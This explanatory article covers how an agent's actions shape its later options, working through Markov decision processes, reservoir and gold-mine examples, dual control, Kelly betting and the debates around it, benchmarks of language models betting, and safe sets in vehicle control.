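# How an agent's own actions change its future options and constraints in sequential decisions

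## How a series of decisions differs from a single choice

A sequential decision problem is a series of choices in which each choice can change the situation, and therefore the options, at the next one. Examples include running a reservoir, treating a patient over several visits and managing an investment fund. The agent, which makes the choices, can be a person, a company or a computer program. Researchers study such problems in operations research, control theory, economics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

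In a one-shot problem, an agent chooses once from a fixed set of options, so it can work out the result of each option and take the best. The same method can go badly wrong in a series of decisions, because the action with the best immediate result may use up money or time that later steps need.

The section *Sequential Decisions* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists four things to consider for each decision in a series: the available actions, the information the agent will have when it acts, the effects of the actions, and how desirable those effects are. All four also matter for a single choice, but in a series the agent's earlier actions help determine which actions are available and what it has had a chance to observe.

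### States, actions and values

Richard Bellman developed the standard mathematics of the subject, which he called dynamic programming. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes a series of decisions that change the state of a system, where the outcomes of earlier decisions guide later ones. His examples included production lines and scheduling patients at a clinic.

Most later work puts this description in the form of a Markov decision process. The version in Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Bellman–Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets*, has these main parts:

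- The state, s, is everything about the present situation that matters for what can happen next, including the agent's resources and commitments.
- The action set, A(s), contains the actions available in state s.
- The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.
- The reward, r(s, a), is the immediate result of taking action a in state s.
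- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down rewards for each step of delay. In short problems it is often simply 1.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The value function, V(s), is the average total result from state s onward if the agent acts as well as possible.

A state is "Markov" if, once the present state and action are given, the earlier history makes no further difference to what comes next. Whether this holds depends largely on how carefully someone has built the model. For example, a reservoir model that tracked the price of water but not the water level would let the owner sell the same water twice. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Büyüktahtakın, 2026) gives the exact requirement for a policy to use the state alone without losing anything: the feasible actions, the immediate costs and the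 probabilities of the next state must all depend on the history only through the state.

Much software does not account for the way the set of available actions, A(s), depends on the state s. Chen and colleagues note that standard programs for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, are typically built for one fixed list of actions or a fixed row of numbers. In queues, inventories and similar operations, the feasible actions depend on how much capacity is currently free. Engineers often have to add a mechanism, such as a mask that blocks infeasible actions, before the standard programs will work.

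The Bellman equation ties these parts together:

V(s) = max over a ∈ A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The symbol Σ stands for a sum over all possible next states s′. For each action available in the state, the equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the states the action could lead to. The value of the state is the largest of these totals, and any action that achieves it is optimal. The second term, the discounted average, is the only difference from a one-shot problem. If every action led to the same future, this term would be the same for all of them, and the agent could rank them by immediate reward alone.

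### A reservoir with ten units of water

Suppose a reservoir holds 10 units of water, and its owner can sell any part of it on any of three days. The price is $4 a unit today. Tomorrow it will be $9 or $1, with equal probability, and the day after it will be $3. Any water left after the third day is worth nothing. The owner wants the highest average income.

The state consists of the day, the current price and the amount of water left, w. The action set contains every amount from 0 to w. Selling an amount q earns q times the price and leaves w − q for later. The horizon, or how many steps ahead a plan looks, is three days, and the discount factor is 1.

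The calculation starts on the last day and works backwards. On day three the owner should sell whatever is left, and each unit is worth $3. On day two the owner should sell everything if the price is $9 and keep everything if it is $1, because a kept unit is worth $3. A unit carried into day two is therefore worth $6, the average of $9 and $3. A unit sold today brings only $4, so the owner should sell nothing today, and the full reservoir is worth $60.

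| What the owner does | Income if tomorrow's price is $9 | Income if it is $1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything today | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Sell everything tomorrow, whatever the price | $90 | $10 | $50 |
| Sell everything on day three | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Wait, sell tomorrow at $9, otherwise sell on day three | $90 | $30 | $60 |

An owner who treats today's decision as a single choice sells everything for $40. The sale also reduces tomorrow's action set to one action, selling nothing, so the owner could not benefit if the price were $9 then.

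The best fixed plan, meaning one that settles every amount in advance, is to sell all the water tomorrow regardless of the price. The average price is $5 a unit tomorrow, compared with $4 today and $3 on the third day, so no fixed plan can average more than $50 in total. The policy averages $10 more entirely because of the low-price case, which happens half the time. In that case, the fixed plan sells ten units at $1 each, while the policy holds them and sells at $3, earning $20 more.

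A policy still cannot use information before it arrives. Operations researchers call this rule non-anticipativity, and Büyüktahtakın writes the pattern as decide, observe, decide. An owner who knew tomorrow's price today would average $65, because they would sell at $4 whenever the next day's price was going to be $1. The patient owner's $60 is also only an average. Half the time they end up with $30, less than the initial offer, and someone who cannot afford that outcome needs a reward function that reflects it.

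### A policy as one large choice

One could object that a series of decisions is still a single choice from a fixed set of options, where each option is a policy. The owner could write down every policy this morning, work out the average income from each and pick the best one.

The objection is formally correct. Bellman called this the classical approach and thought it reasonable but often impractical. Even the small reservoir has 66 fixed plans and 506 policies if the owner sells in whole units and empties it on the last day. A reservoir with ten possible water levels and ten possible prices has 100 states each day. If the owner can sell one unit or hold in each state, there are 2^100 possible rules for that day alone, or about 10^30. The Bellman equation replaces that enumeration with 100 comparisons a day.

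Bellman traced the difficulty to "a demand for too much information". To act now, an agent needs only a rule for the state it is in, not a complete list of its future decisions. He made this precise in his principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that the first decision led to.

The principle also shows a problem with treating the series as one large choice, which more computing power would not solve. A policy chosen at the start achieves its calculated value only if the agent carries it out, and the later steps must still be worth taking when they arrive. The reservoir policy meets this second condition. If tomorrow's price turns out to be $1, holding the water is the best action whether judged today or tomorrow.

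This can fail even when nothing unexpected happens. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans future consumption and is free to revise the plan later. Suppose this person gives money now a weight of 1, money in one year a weight of 0.5 and money in two years a weight of 0.45. If offered $100 in one year or $120 in two, they plan to wait for the $120, because 120 × 0.45 = 54 is more than 100 × 0.5 = 50. A year later the choice is between $100 now and $120 in a year, and they take the $100, because 100 is more than 120 × 0.5 = 60, so their plan was time-inconsistent. Strotz showed that, in his model, only discounting at a constant rate, as the factor γ does, guarantees that a person avoids such reversals, because the relative weight of two dates then stays the same as they approach.

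People who foresee the problem can remove the tempting option in advance, which Strotz called precommitment, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which he called consistent planning. With precommitment, a smaller action set makes people better off by their own present standards, whereas in the Bellman equation, deleting an action from A(s) can never raise V(s). Strotz suspected that people precommit less than his theory would suggest because the future is uncertain, and they will also pay to keep options open.

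### What an action can change

In the reservoir example, a sale changes only the water level. More generally, an action can change the agent's resources, its constraints, how its environment responds, the information it has, and the inputs to its later choices. The state includes any of these that affect what can happen next.

The plainest case is the loss of a resource, which can end the series altogether. Bellman imagined a single delicate machine and two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza. A dig in either mine extracts a fixed fraction of the remaining gold with some probability, and otherwise yields nothing and wrecks the machine for good. Suppose the next dig at Anaconda would bring 50 units of gold and succeeds 60% of the time, while the next dig at Bonanza would bring 25 units and succeeds 90% of the time. As a single choice, Anaconda is better, with an average of 30 units against 22.5.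 But if the plan is to dig once in each mine, starting with Bonanza averages 49.5 units and starting with Anaconda averages 43.5, because a breakdown on the first dig also forfeits the gold from the second, and a breakdown is more likely at Anaconda. Bellman's solution is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected gain to expected loss, which here is the expected gold from the next dig divided by the chance of wrecking the machine. The ratio is 75 for Anaconda and 225 for Bonanza. He added that this simple rule does not hold in more complicated problems, and cited a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro.

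Constraints often change with resources. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, use a standard example from economics in which a consumer lives for two periods and cannot spend more than they have. If the consumer starts with $100, earns 5% interest and has no later income, spending $80 now limits spending in the second period to $21. The decision about how much to spend now therefore also fixes how much the consumer saves and the most they can spend later. Some constraints don't involve a budget. For example, a car that speeds up has fewer places where it can still stop in time.

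The reservoir owner's sales had no effect on the price. A much larger seller would push the price down by selling, and would have to plan for that. A Markov decision process can express this easily because the probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends on the action. Stochastic programming, a related method, usually treats the odds of each outcome as given. *MDP modeling for multi-stage stochastic programs* (Morton, Dowson and Pagnoncelli, 2026) extends the method so that decisions can alter the odds. The extension breaks convexity, the mathematical property that lets the paper's algorithms handle thousands of variables, so they have to rely on approximations.

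An agent's effect on its own later inputs matters most when it chooses actions based on a record that includes its past behaviour. Language-model agents, which act through tools step by step and see the results, work this way. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts training such agents with an older kind of training, in which the model gives one response to a prompt and the decision problem has a horizon of one step. An agent that uses tools has a longer horizon, and its actions affect the states it meets later. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the agent chooses each action based on a history of all its earlier observations and actions. A mistake on the third turn is therefore part of the input on the fourth and every later turn.

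### Acting in order to learn

An action can also change what the agent knows. A doctor may order a test that does nothing for the patient's health, and may even do some harm, because the result will guide the treatment. The control theorist A. A. Feldbaum called this general problem dual control in 1960. Corva (2026) explains in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* that the controller of an uncertain process has to steer the process towards the goal and, at the same time, probe it to find out how it works, so that the controller can steer better later.

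The Bellman equation can account for information if the state includes the agent's beliefs. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) starts from a model in which the agent observes its input multiplied by an unknown quantity, plus noise. In the simplest version, the belief consists of a best estimate and a variance, P, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. After an input u, the variance becomes P·σ² / (σ² + u²·P), where σ² is the variance of the noise. An input of zero leaves P unchanged because the observation is then pure noise. If P and σ² are both 1, an input of 1 halves the variance and an input of 3 cuts it to a tenth. The best input for the present step may therefore be a poor one over the whole horizon.

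Actions can also affect the quality of measurements. Corva describes a sensor that becomes noisier as the system moves away from zero. Before the next measurement, the agent's uncertainty about the system's position has a variance of 2, whichever way it acts. The measurement reduces that variance to about 0.67 if the agent stays at zero, but only to about 1.43 if it moves two units away.

The usual shortcut is certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate were correct. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, note that this policy is optimal in one classical problem, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. In that problem, the controller's actions change the system's state but don't affect how accurately the controller knows it. When actions do affect that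 accuracy, the shortcut can perform poorly.

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) measures how much a controller can gain by acting to learn. It uses a two-step problem, with 10,000 simulated runs for each first input tried. A constant drift pushes a system away from zero, and the controller is penalized for both the distance from zero and its own effort. It does not know the gain, which determines how strongly and in which direction its input moves the system. In one case, its initial estimate of the gain is zero. A certainty-equivalent controller, which acts as if its estimate were correct, does nothing because it expects any effort to be wasted. It therefore learns nothing about the gain and does nothing on the second step either, for an average penalty of 24.10. The best first input is 1.67, which lowers the average penalty to 17.60. According to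 the initial estimate, this input has no effect on the system, so the only reason to use it is to learn about the gain.

More experimentation is not always better. In another case from the same paper, the initial estimate of the gain is −0.5, with the same uncertainty. The certainty-equivalent controller starts with an input of 5.30, which gives an average cost of 17.18. The best first input is only 2.46, which gives an average cost of 12.50. When the gain is poorly known, a large input produces a wide spread of outcomes. Bar-Shalom and Tse call the need for restraint "caution", and in five of their seven cases the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one.

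More data will not necessarily correct a wrong estimate. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) describes a learner that controls a linear system, where the next state is A times the current state plus B times the input, plus noise. If the learner always sets its input to K times the state, the data depend on A and B only through A + BK. With K = −0.5, a system with A = 1 and B = 1 behaves exactly like one with A = 0.8 and B = 0.6, since A + BK is 0.5 in both, and the learner cannot tell them apart however long it runs. The same paper proves that in certain problems where some inputs carry no cost, a certainty-equivalent learner, which acts as if its current estimates were correct, can nevertheless do almost as well as a controller that knew the system from the start.

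In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) derives a controller that probes the system only when doing so is worthwhile. In his model, it may be unknown which way the input pushes the system, and if the system is also unstable, no fixed linear rule can stabilise it. Rantzer's controller adds a random component to its input until it has enough data. In his simulation, it stays idle for the first three steps, when there is little to gain from exploring, then randomises its input for a single step and quickly learns the unknown parameters.

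## Repeated bets from one bankroll

Suppose a gambler has $25, with no other funds, and can bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The bets pay even odds, so a winning $5 stake earns $5. The gambler can stake any part of their money on each flip. They know the coin's bias, so they have nothing to learn by experimenting, and their bets do not affect the coin. A bet changes only the bankroll, the money left for later bets.

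If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the bankroll on heads, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average multiplier is 0.6(1 + f) + 0.4(1 − f) = 1 + 0.2f. This is largest when f is 1, so staking everything maximises expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet.

Planning ahead gives the same answer. With one bet left, a bankroll of w is worth 1.2w on average. With two left, the gambler maximizes the average of 1.2 times the next bankroll, again by staking everything. Over ten bets, average wealth rises to 6.2 times the starting amount, or $155. But the gambler ends with $25,600 if all ten flips land heads, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or 0.6%, and with nothing otherwise.

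In every other case they reach ruin, where the only stake they can place is zero, however good the coin is. (Someone who borrows to bet more than they own can end up owing more than they have, as the investment firm Archegos did in 2021.) The Bellman equation accounts for ruin by giving it a value of zero, but the small chance of $25,600 still raises the average above that of any other policy. The problem is therefore the objective of maximising expected wealth, since a gambler who plans perfectly for it will almost certainly go broke.

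### Kelly's rule

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who receives advance news of results over an unreliable wire. The gambler could maximise expected capital by staking everything each time, but would eventually go broke with probability one. Kelly instead maximised the long-run growth rate of the gambler's capital.

After N bets with W wins and L losses, a starting bankroll V₀ becomes V₀(1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L. Taking the logarithm of the total growth and dividing by N gives the growth rate per bet:

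(W/N) · ln(1 + f) + (L/N) · ln(1 − f)

As the number of bets increases, the share of wins approaches 0.6 and the share of losses approaches 0.4. The growth rate therefore approaches

g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of wealth from a single bet. At the maximum, the derivative 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f) equals zero, which gives f = 0.2. The gambler should stake 20% of the current bankroll each time, which is $5 at first, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. In general, if the chance of winning is p and a win earns r dollars for each dollar staked, the Kelly stake is (rp − (1 − p))/r. If the Kelly stake is negative, the gambler should not bet.

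At 20%, g is about 0.0201, so wealth typically grows by about 2% a bet. The table compares four stakes for a gambler who starts with $25 and makes 100 bets. The median is the gambler's final wealth after exactly 60 heads and 40 tails.

| Stake | Average growth per bet | Typical growth per bet | Average wealth after 100 bets | Median wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $181 | $113 |
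| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $1,263 | $187 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $55,000 | $20 |
| 100% | 20% | Total loss | $2.1 billion | $0 |

At a 40% stake, one win and one loss multiply the bankroll by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the extra wins from a favourable coin do not quite make up for that loss. Typical growth turns negative at a stake of about 39%. Average wealth keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky gamblers win enormous amounts.

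If money is infinitely divisible, a gambler who always stakes 40% of the bankroll never reaches exactly zero. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) therefore defines ruin more broadly, to mean that wealth is certain to eventually fall below any positive level. Always staking 40% leads to ruin under this definition.

### When the gambler can take one bet at a time

A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth does not need to plan ahead. With bankroll w and n bets left, the value function is ln(w) + 0.0201n. The second term does not depend on the bankroll, so today's stake does not affect how much later bets will add. The best stake for a single bet is therefore also the best one for the series. Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", not because of how the gambler valued money.

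He contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. A loss this week does not reduce next week's dollar, so each week's bet is a separate problem. The gambler should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return.

If the bets are independent, powers of wealth, such as the square root, also have this property. So does expected wealth itself, which is why planning ahead did not change the decision to stake everything. With a power, future bets multiply the value of the bankroll by some factor. If the next bet's odds depend on this one's outcome, the factor differs between a win and a loss, and the gambler has to allow for that when choosing today's stake. With the logarithm, future bets only add a term that does not depend on the stake, so the property holds even when bets are dependent, as Ziemba (2016) notes in *A response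 to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*.

Most other objectives require planning. Suppose the gambler needs $50 to pay a debt and has no use for any other amount. With one bet left, they should stake all $25, for a 60% chance of success. With three bets left, the best first stake is $12.50, which raises the chance to 64.8% because a loss leaves enough money to try again.

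A minimum stake can have the same effect even on a gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of their bankroll. Suppose the minimum is $5 and the bankroll is $12. With one bet left, the gambler should decline a $5 bet, which is about 42% of the bankroll, because it lowers the expected logarithm by 0.0066. With two bets left, they should accept it. A win would bring the bankroll to $17, where another $5 bet adds 0.0154 to the expected logarithm. The gambler has a 60% chance of winning the first bet, so the option to bet again adds 0.0092 on average, which is more than the 0.0066 lost on the first bet.

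### Samuelson's objection

Kelly acknowledged that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. The economist Paul Samuelson based his long campaign against the rule on this point. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 essay, Samuelson (2011) accepts that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he does if they both make enough bets. He objected that he was trying to satisfy his own taste for risk, not to beat other gamblers.

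In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors. Tom values wealth w by its square root, Dick by its logarithm, and Harriet, the most cautious, by −1/w. On the 60/40 coin, Tom's best stake is about 38% of his bankroll, Dick's is 20% and Harriet's is about 10%, however many bets remain. Tom's wealth typically grows by only 0.1% a bet at his 38% stake, but he accepts this slow growth for a better chance of a fortune.

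Tom has no reason to copy Dick in a longer series of bets. To Tom, betting his own stake once would be as good as a guaranteed 4% gain, and betting Dick's would be as good as a guaranteed 3% gain. Over 100 bets this difference compounds, so Tom's own policy would be as good to him as a guaranteed 50 times his starting money, and Dick's only 20 times.

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, explain where such differences come from. (This is Larry Samuelson, a different economist.) In the long run, an investor like Tom or Harriet bets like a Kelly bettor who expects an unusual proportion of good and bad outcomes. Tom bets as if the coin landed heads 69% of the time, and Harriet as if it landed heads 55% of the time. Both know the true figure is 60% and that a long series is very unlikely to differ so much from it. But in the rare series that do, their wealth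 is so high or so low that it dominates their expected utility, the average of how much they value each outcome. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people should let such unlikely outcomes determine their choices.

Ziemba, who advised investors on Kelly betting, agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct, but defends the rule because it has properties many people want. It maximises median wealth, takes the least time to reach large goals, and is certain to overtake any essentially different strategy eventually. He also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz's observation that the logarithm is optimal in the limit if an investor cares about the growth rate achieved, and not about final wealth as such. The dispute is then about what the investor values, which can't be settled mathematically.

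A gambler who follows the Kelly rule can still lose almost all of the bankroll over a long series of favourable bets. Ziemba reports a simulation in which a gambler starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 trials of Kelly betting, median final wealth was $17,269, but 130 trials ended without a profit and the worst ended with $18.

### The dispute over ergodicity

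In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), the physicist Ole Peters interprets the expected logarithm as the rate at which one person's wealth grows over time, not just as one taste among many. If a large group of gamblers each stake 40% on the coin, the group's average wealth grows by 8% a bet, while almost every member's wealth eventually shrinks. A quantity is called ergodic if its average over time equals its average across possible outcomes, and wealth here is not ergodic. Peters develops this into a general criticism of economics in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019).

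According to Peters, people should maximise the growth rate that fits their circumstances. This means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains compound, and expected wealth when they add up, as for the man with a dollar a week. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tested whether people make this switch, and its subjects' choices were close to what Peters recommends in both cases. This is evidence about how people behave, so it does not show that Tom and Harriet are making a mistake.

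Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) gave the economists' reply to Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), their paper shows that Peters's work rests entirely on elementary misunderstandings.

Under expected-utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, each person decides how much a large gain matters compared with a large loss. The theory does not require people to maximise average wealth, and it does not assume that averages over time and across outcomes are equal. Peters's argument is strongest when a person has enough bets ahead for luck to nearly even out, which can take a long time. A gambler who stakes 20% of their bankroll on each toss of the coin has a 37% chance of being behind after ten bets and an 18% chance after 100. How much weight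 to give those outcomes is still a matter of preference, as Samuelson maintained. But Peters gives a good reason to look at the typical result as well as the average, particularly for someone who cannot start again after a large loss.

### When the odds are only estimates

A Kelly bettor needs to know the probability of winning but usually has only an estimate. Suppose the gambler believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. The gambler will stake 20% of the bankroll when the correct stake is 10%, and typical growth will be almost zero instead of 0.5% a bet. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake only a set fraction of the Kelly amount, such as a half or a quarter, a practice known as fractional Kelly.

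Uncertainty does not by itself justify a smaller stake. If the coin is equally likely to be a 55% coin or a 65% coin, the next flip still has a 60% chance of landing heads, and 20% is still the best stake. Betting less makes sense because bets that look unusually good tend to be worse than they look. A gambler who tests many coins and picks the most promising will often choose one that had a lucky run during the test.

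*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) corrects the Kelly stake by multiplying it by s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the variance of the true advantages across the available bets and τ² is the variance of the errors in estimating them. This is equivalent to shrinking the estimate towards the average bet and then staking the full Kelly amount. For example, if the average coin is fair and the two variances are equal, the multiplier is one half. An estimate of 60% shrinks to 55%, which reduces the full Kelly stake from 20% to 10%.

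A gambler who knows the odds may still prefer a smaller stake because it makes wealth less volatile. *Optimal Betting* (2025) derives fractional Kelly by weighing growth against variance. On the 60/40 coin, half the Kelly stake gives three-quarters of the growth with about half the volatility. In Ziemba's simulation, half Kelly reduced the number of trials without a profit from 130 to 46. It also lowered the median final wealth to $8,043, and only one trial ended above $100,000, compared with 166 under full Kelly.

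Errors in the model of risk also leave less room to overbet. *Betting Around the Clock* compares a standard model of investment returns with one in which market activity speeds up and slows down at random. In its example, typical growth reaches zero at a stake of about 12% in the standard model but about 8% in the second. An investor who relies on the standard model and stakes 10% may therefore be heading for ruin without knowing it.

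### How people bet on the coin

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each to bet on a simulated 60/40 coin for half an hour, which allowed about 300 flips. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Haghani and Dewey told them the odds and promised to pay out their final balance up to a maximum. Players learned that the maximum was $250 only if they placed a bet that could take them to it.

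Only 21% of the players reached the maximum, defined as at least $200, and 28% went bust, defined as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91. In simulations, players who always staked a fixed 10%, 15% or 20% of their balance reached the maximum 95% of the time, and their average payout was just under $240.

The average stake was 15%, which would have been sensible if players had kept to it. But they varied their bets erratically, and some bet more after losses to try to win the money back. Eighteen players staked everything on a single flip. Only five of the 61 had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those did little more than break even or double their money.

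The Kelly stake was not exactly optimal here because of the maximum payout. Players also had money outside the game, so betting more than the Kelly stake could be reasonable. Neither fact explains the bets on tails, which lose 20% of the stake on average. Of the 61 players, 41 bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times.

### How language models bet

Tests of language models have used harder games. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave each of five leading models of early 2026 a simulated bankroll to bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football. Each model played the season five times. It received historical data, could write its own forecasting programs, and had to place at least one bet on each of about 120 match days. Its score was the total change in the logarithm of its bankroll.

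All five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2%, while the other three lost between 52% and 90%. Six of the 25 runs ended with nothing, and only three made a profit. In seven runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when placing bets. In one of these runs, Kimi K2.5 accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match, which ended the run.

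Bet sizing only partly explains these results. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were worse than the bookmakers', and the bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%. The Kelly stake is zero for a bettor without an advantage, and the closest the rules allowed was a penny on each match day. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked this out and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.

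Fractional Kelly is common in trading programs built on such forecasts. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which trades in prediction markets, stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities are estimates. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), many models lost their entire bankroll when full Kelly stakes relied on badly estimated advantages. Some systems do not adjust their positions for risk. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a fixed setting determined the size of the agents' positions relative to their own money, even as market volatility varied 5.7-fold.

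In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) removed the forecasting problem by using a slot machine on which the player loses 10% of each stake on average, so the best choice is to stop immediately. The small model LLaMA-3.1-8B started each game with $100. It went bankrupt in 2% of games when the stake was always $70, in 5% when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake of up to $70 every round.

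Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from being able to choose again after a loss, which lets the model chase its losses. The rules may also explain part of the gap in bankruptcies between the two groups. A model that loses $70 in the first round has $30 left, which is too little to repeat a fixed $70 bet but enough for several smaller ones. In a separate test on three other models, Lee and colleagues set the same maximum stake for both groups, at levels from $10 to $70. On average, models that chose their own stakes also went bankrupt more often in this test than models that had to stake the maximum every round, even though the models that chose usually bet less.

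## A car that must be able to stop

An agent can lose its last good option while everything still looks normal, unlike a gambler, who can see from the bankroll that he has gone broke. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall across the whole road, and full braking takes 8 m/s off its speed every second. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so at 26 metres from the wall the driver can still stop in time. At 24 metres the car has not yet broken the only rule, which is not to hit the wall, but even with full braking it will hit the wall at 4 m/s.

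According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that seem to break no constraint now can still lead to states from which disaster is unavoidable. Checking only for broken constraints can therefore reveal the danger too late. Engineers need to know in advance from which states disaster can still be avoided.

### Finding the safe set

At a constant braking rate a, a car takes v/a seconds to stop from speed v. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2a metres. The safe set, meaning the states from which some policy can keep every constraint for good, therefore contains every state with

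d ≥ v² / 2a

where d is the distance to the wall. With brakes of 8 m/s², the car needs 6.25 metres at 10 m/s, 25 metres at 20 m/s and 56.25 metres at 30 m/s.

Few systems have such a simple formula. A more general method starts with a list of all the states that break no constraint. It removes every state in which no available action leads to a state still on the list, and repeats this until a round removes nothing.

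For example, suppose a car moves along a row of squares. At each step the driver raises or lowers the speed by one, or keeps it the same, and the car then moves forward as many squares as its new speed. The table shows how many free squares the car needs ahead of it to stay on the list.

| Speed | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
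| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If the top speed is 4, a fourth round removes nothing, so the last column gives the safe set. Under the hardest braking, a car at speed 4 with five free squares moves three squares, then two, and then has to move one more with no square left. It can obey the rule for two steps but not for three, so the third round removes it.

The course notes *Recursive feasibility* write one round as C(i+1) = Pre(C(i)) ∩ C(i), where C(i) is the current list and Pre(C(i)) contains every state from which some action leads into C(i). The notes apply this to an unstable system with two state variables, each limited to values between −10 and 10. The list starts as a region with an area of 400, shrinks to 250 after one round and settles at 64 after 46 rounds. So 84% of the states that satisfy the limits cannot keep satisfying them.

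The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, a general theory of such sets, from the 1970s onwards. The safe set is called the viability kernel, and the theory describes which actions keep a system inside it. The driver can take almost any action far from the wall, but must brake fully at exactly 25 metres, the kernel's boundary, to stay inside it.

A stricter set, the invariance kernel, contains the states from which every possible course of events satisfies the constraints. The viability kernel suits a system with a competent controller, because it requires only that at least one course satisfies them. A passenger who doesn't trust the driver would want the car to be in the invariance kernel.

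### Why a short plan can lead into a trap

Model predictive control is a common way to run vehicles and industrial plants. At each step, the controller calculates the best series of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first action, and recalculates from the new state. If the horizon is too short, a plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead out of the safe set.

At 20 m/s, a half-second plan covers 10 metres. A controller that brakes only when the car would otherwise hit the wall within that half-second starts braking 10 metres from the wall. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at more than 15 m/s.

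Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this in an emergency-braking task. The controller has to avoid a fixed obstacle with as little braking effort as possible. It acts every 0.1 seconds, and the car can brake at up to 10 m/s². When the controller plans five steps ahead, it crashes. Its plans at the second and third steps differ from what it later does, because they leave out constraints beyond the five-step horizon. By the fourth step it is braking as hard as it can, but the collision is already unavoidable. When it plans ten steps ahead, it avoids a crash from almost every state in the safe set.

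A short horizon causes two errors. The controller finds an acceptable plan in some states where a crash is already unavoidable, and it crashes from other states that a more careful policy would have survived. Yang and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the horizon grows.

A controller has recursive feasibility if finding a plan at one step guarantees that it can find one at the next. *Recursive feasibility* gives an example of a controller without this property. An object's position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. The object starts at position −1 with velocity 1, and the controller can change the velocity by at most 0.25 per step. The controller finds a three-step plan and carries out the first action. At the next step no plan exists, and the program returns no answer.

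The reason is that even the hardest braking takes the object to positions −0.1, 0.55, 0.95 and 1.1, so it breaks the limit on the fourth step, one step after the first plan ends. The starting state was just outside the safe set, since the highest safe velocity at position −1 is 0.975. The problem disappears if the controller can change the velocity by 0.3 per step.

The usual fix is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in the safe set, or in a smaller region where the system can remain. After the controller takes the first action, the rest of the old plan is still available, and from its final state at least one more action keeps the system inside the region. Adding that action gives a complete new plan, so the controller can always find one if its model is accurate.

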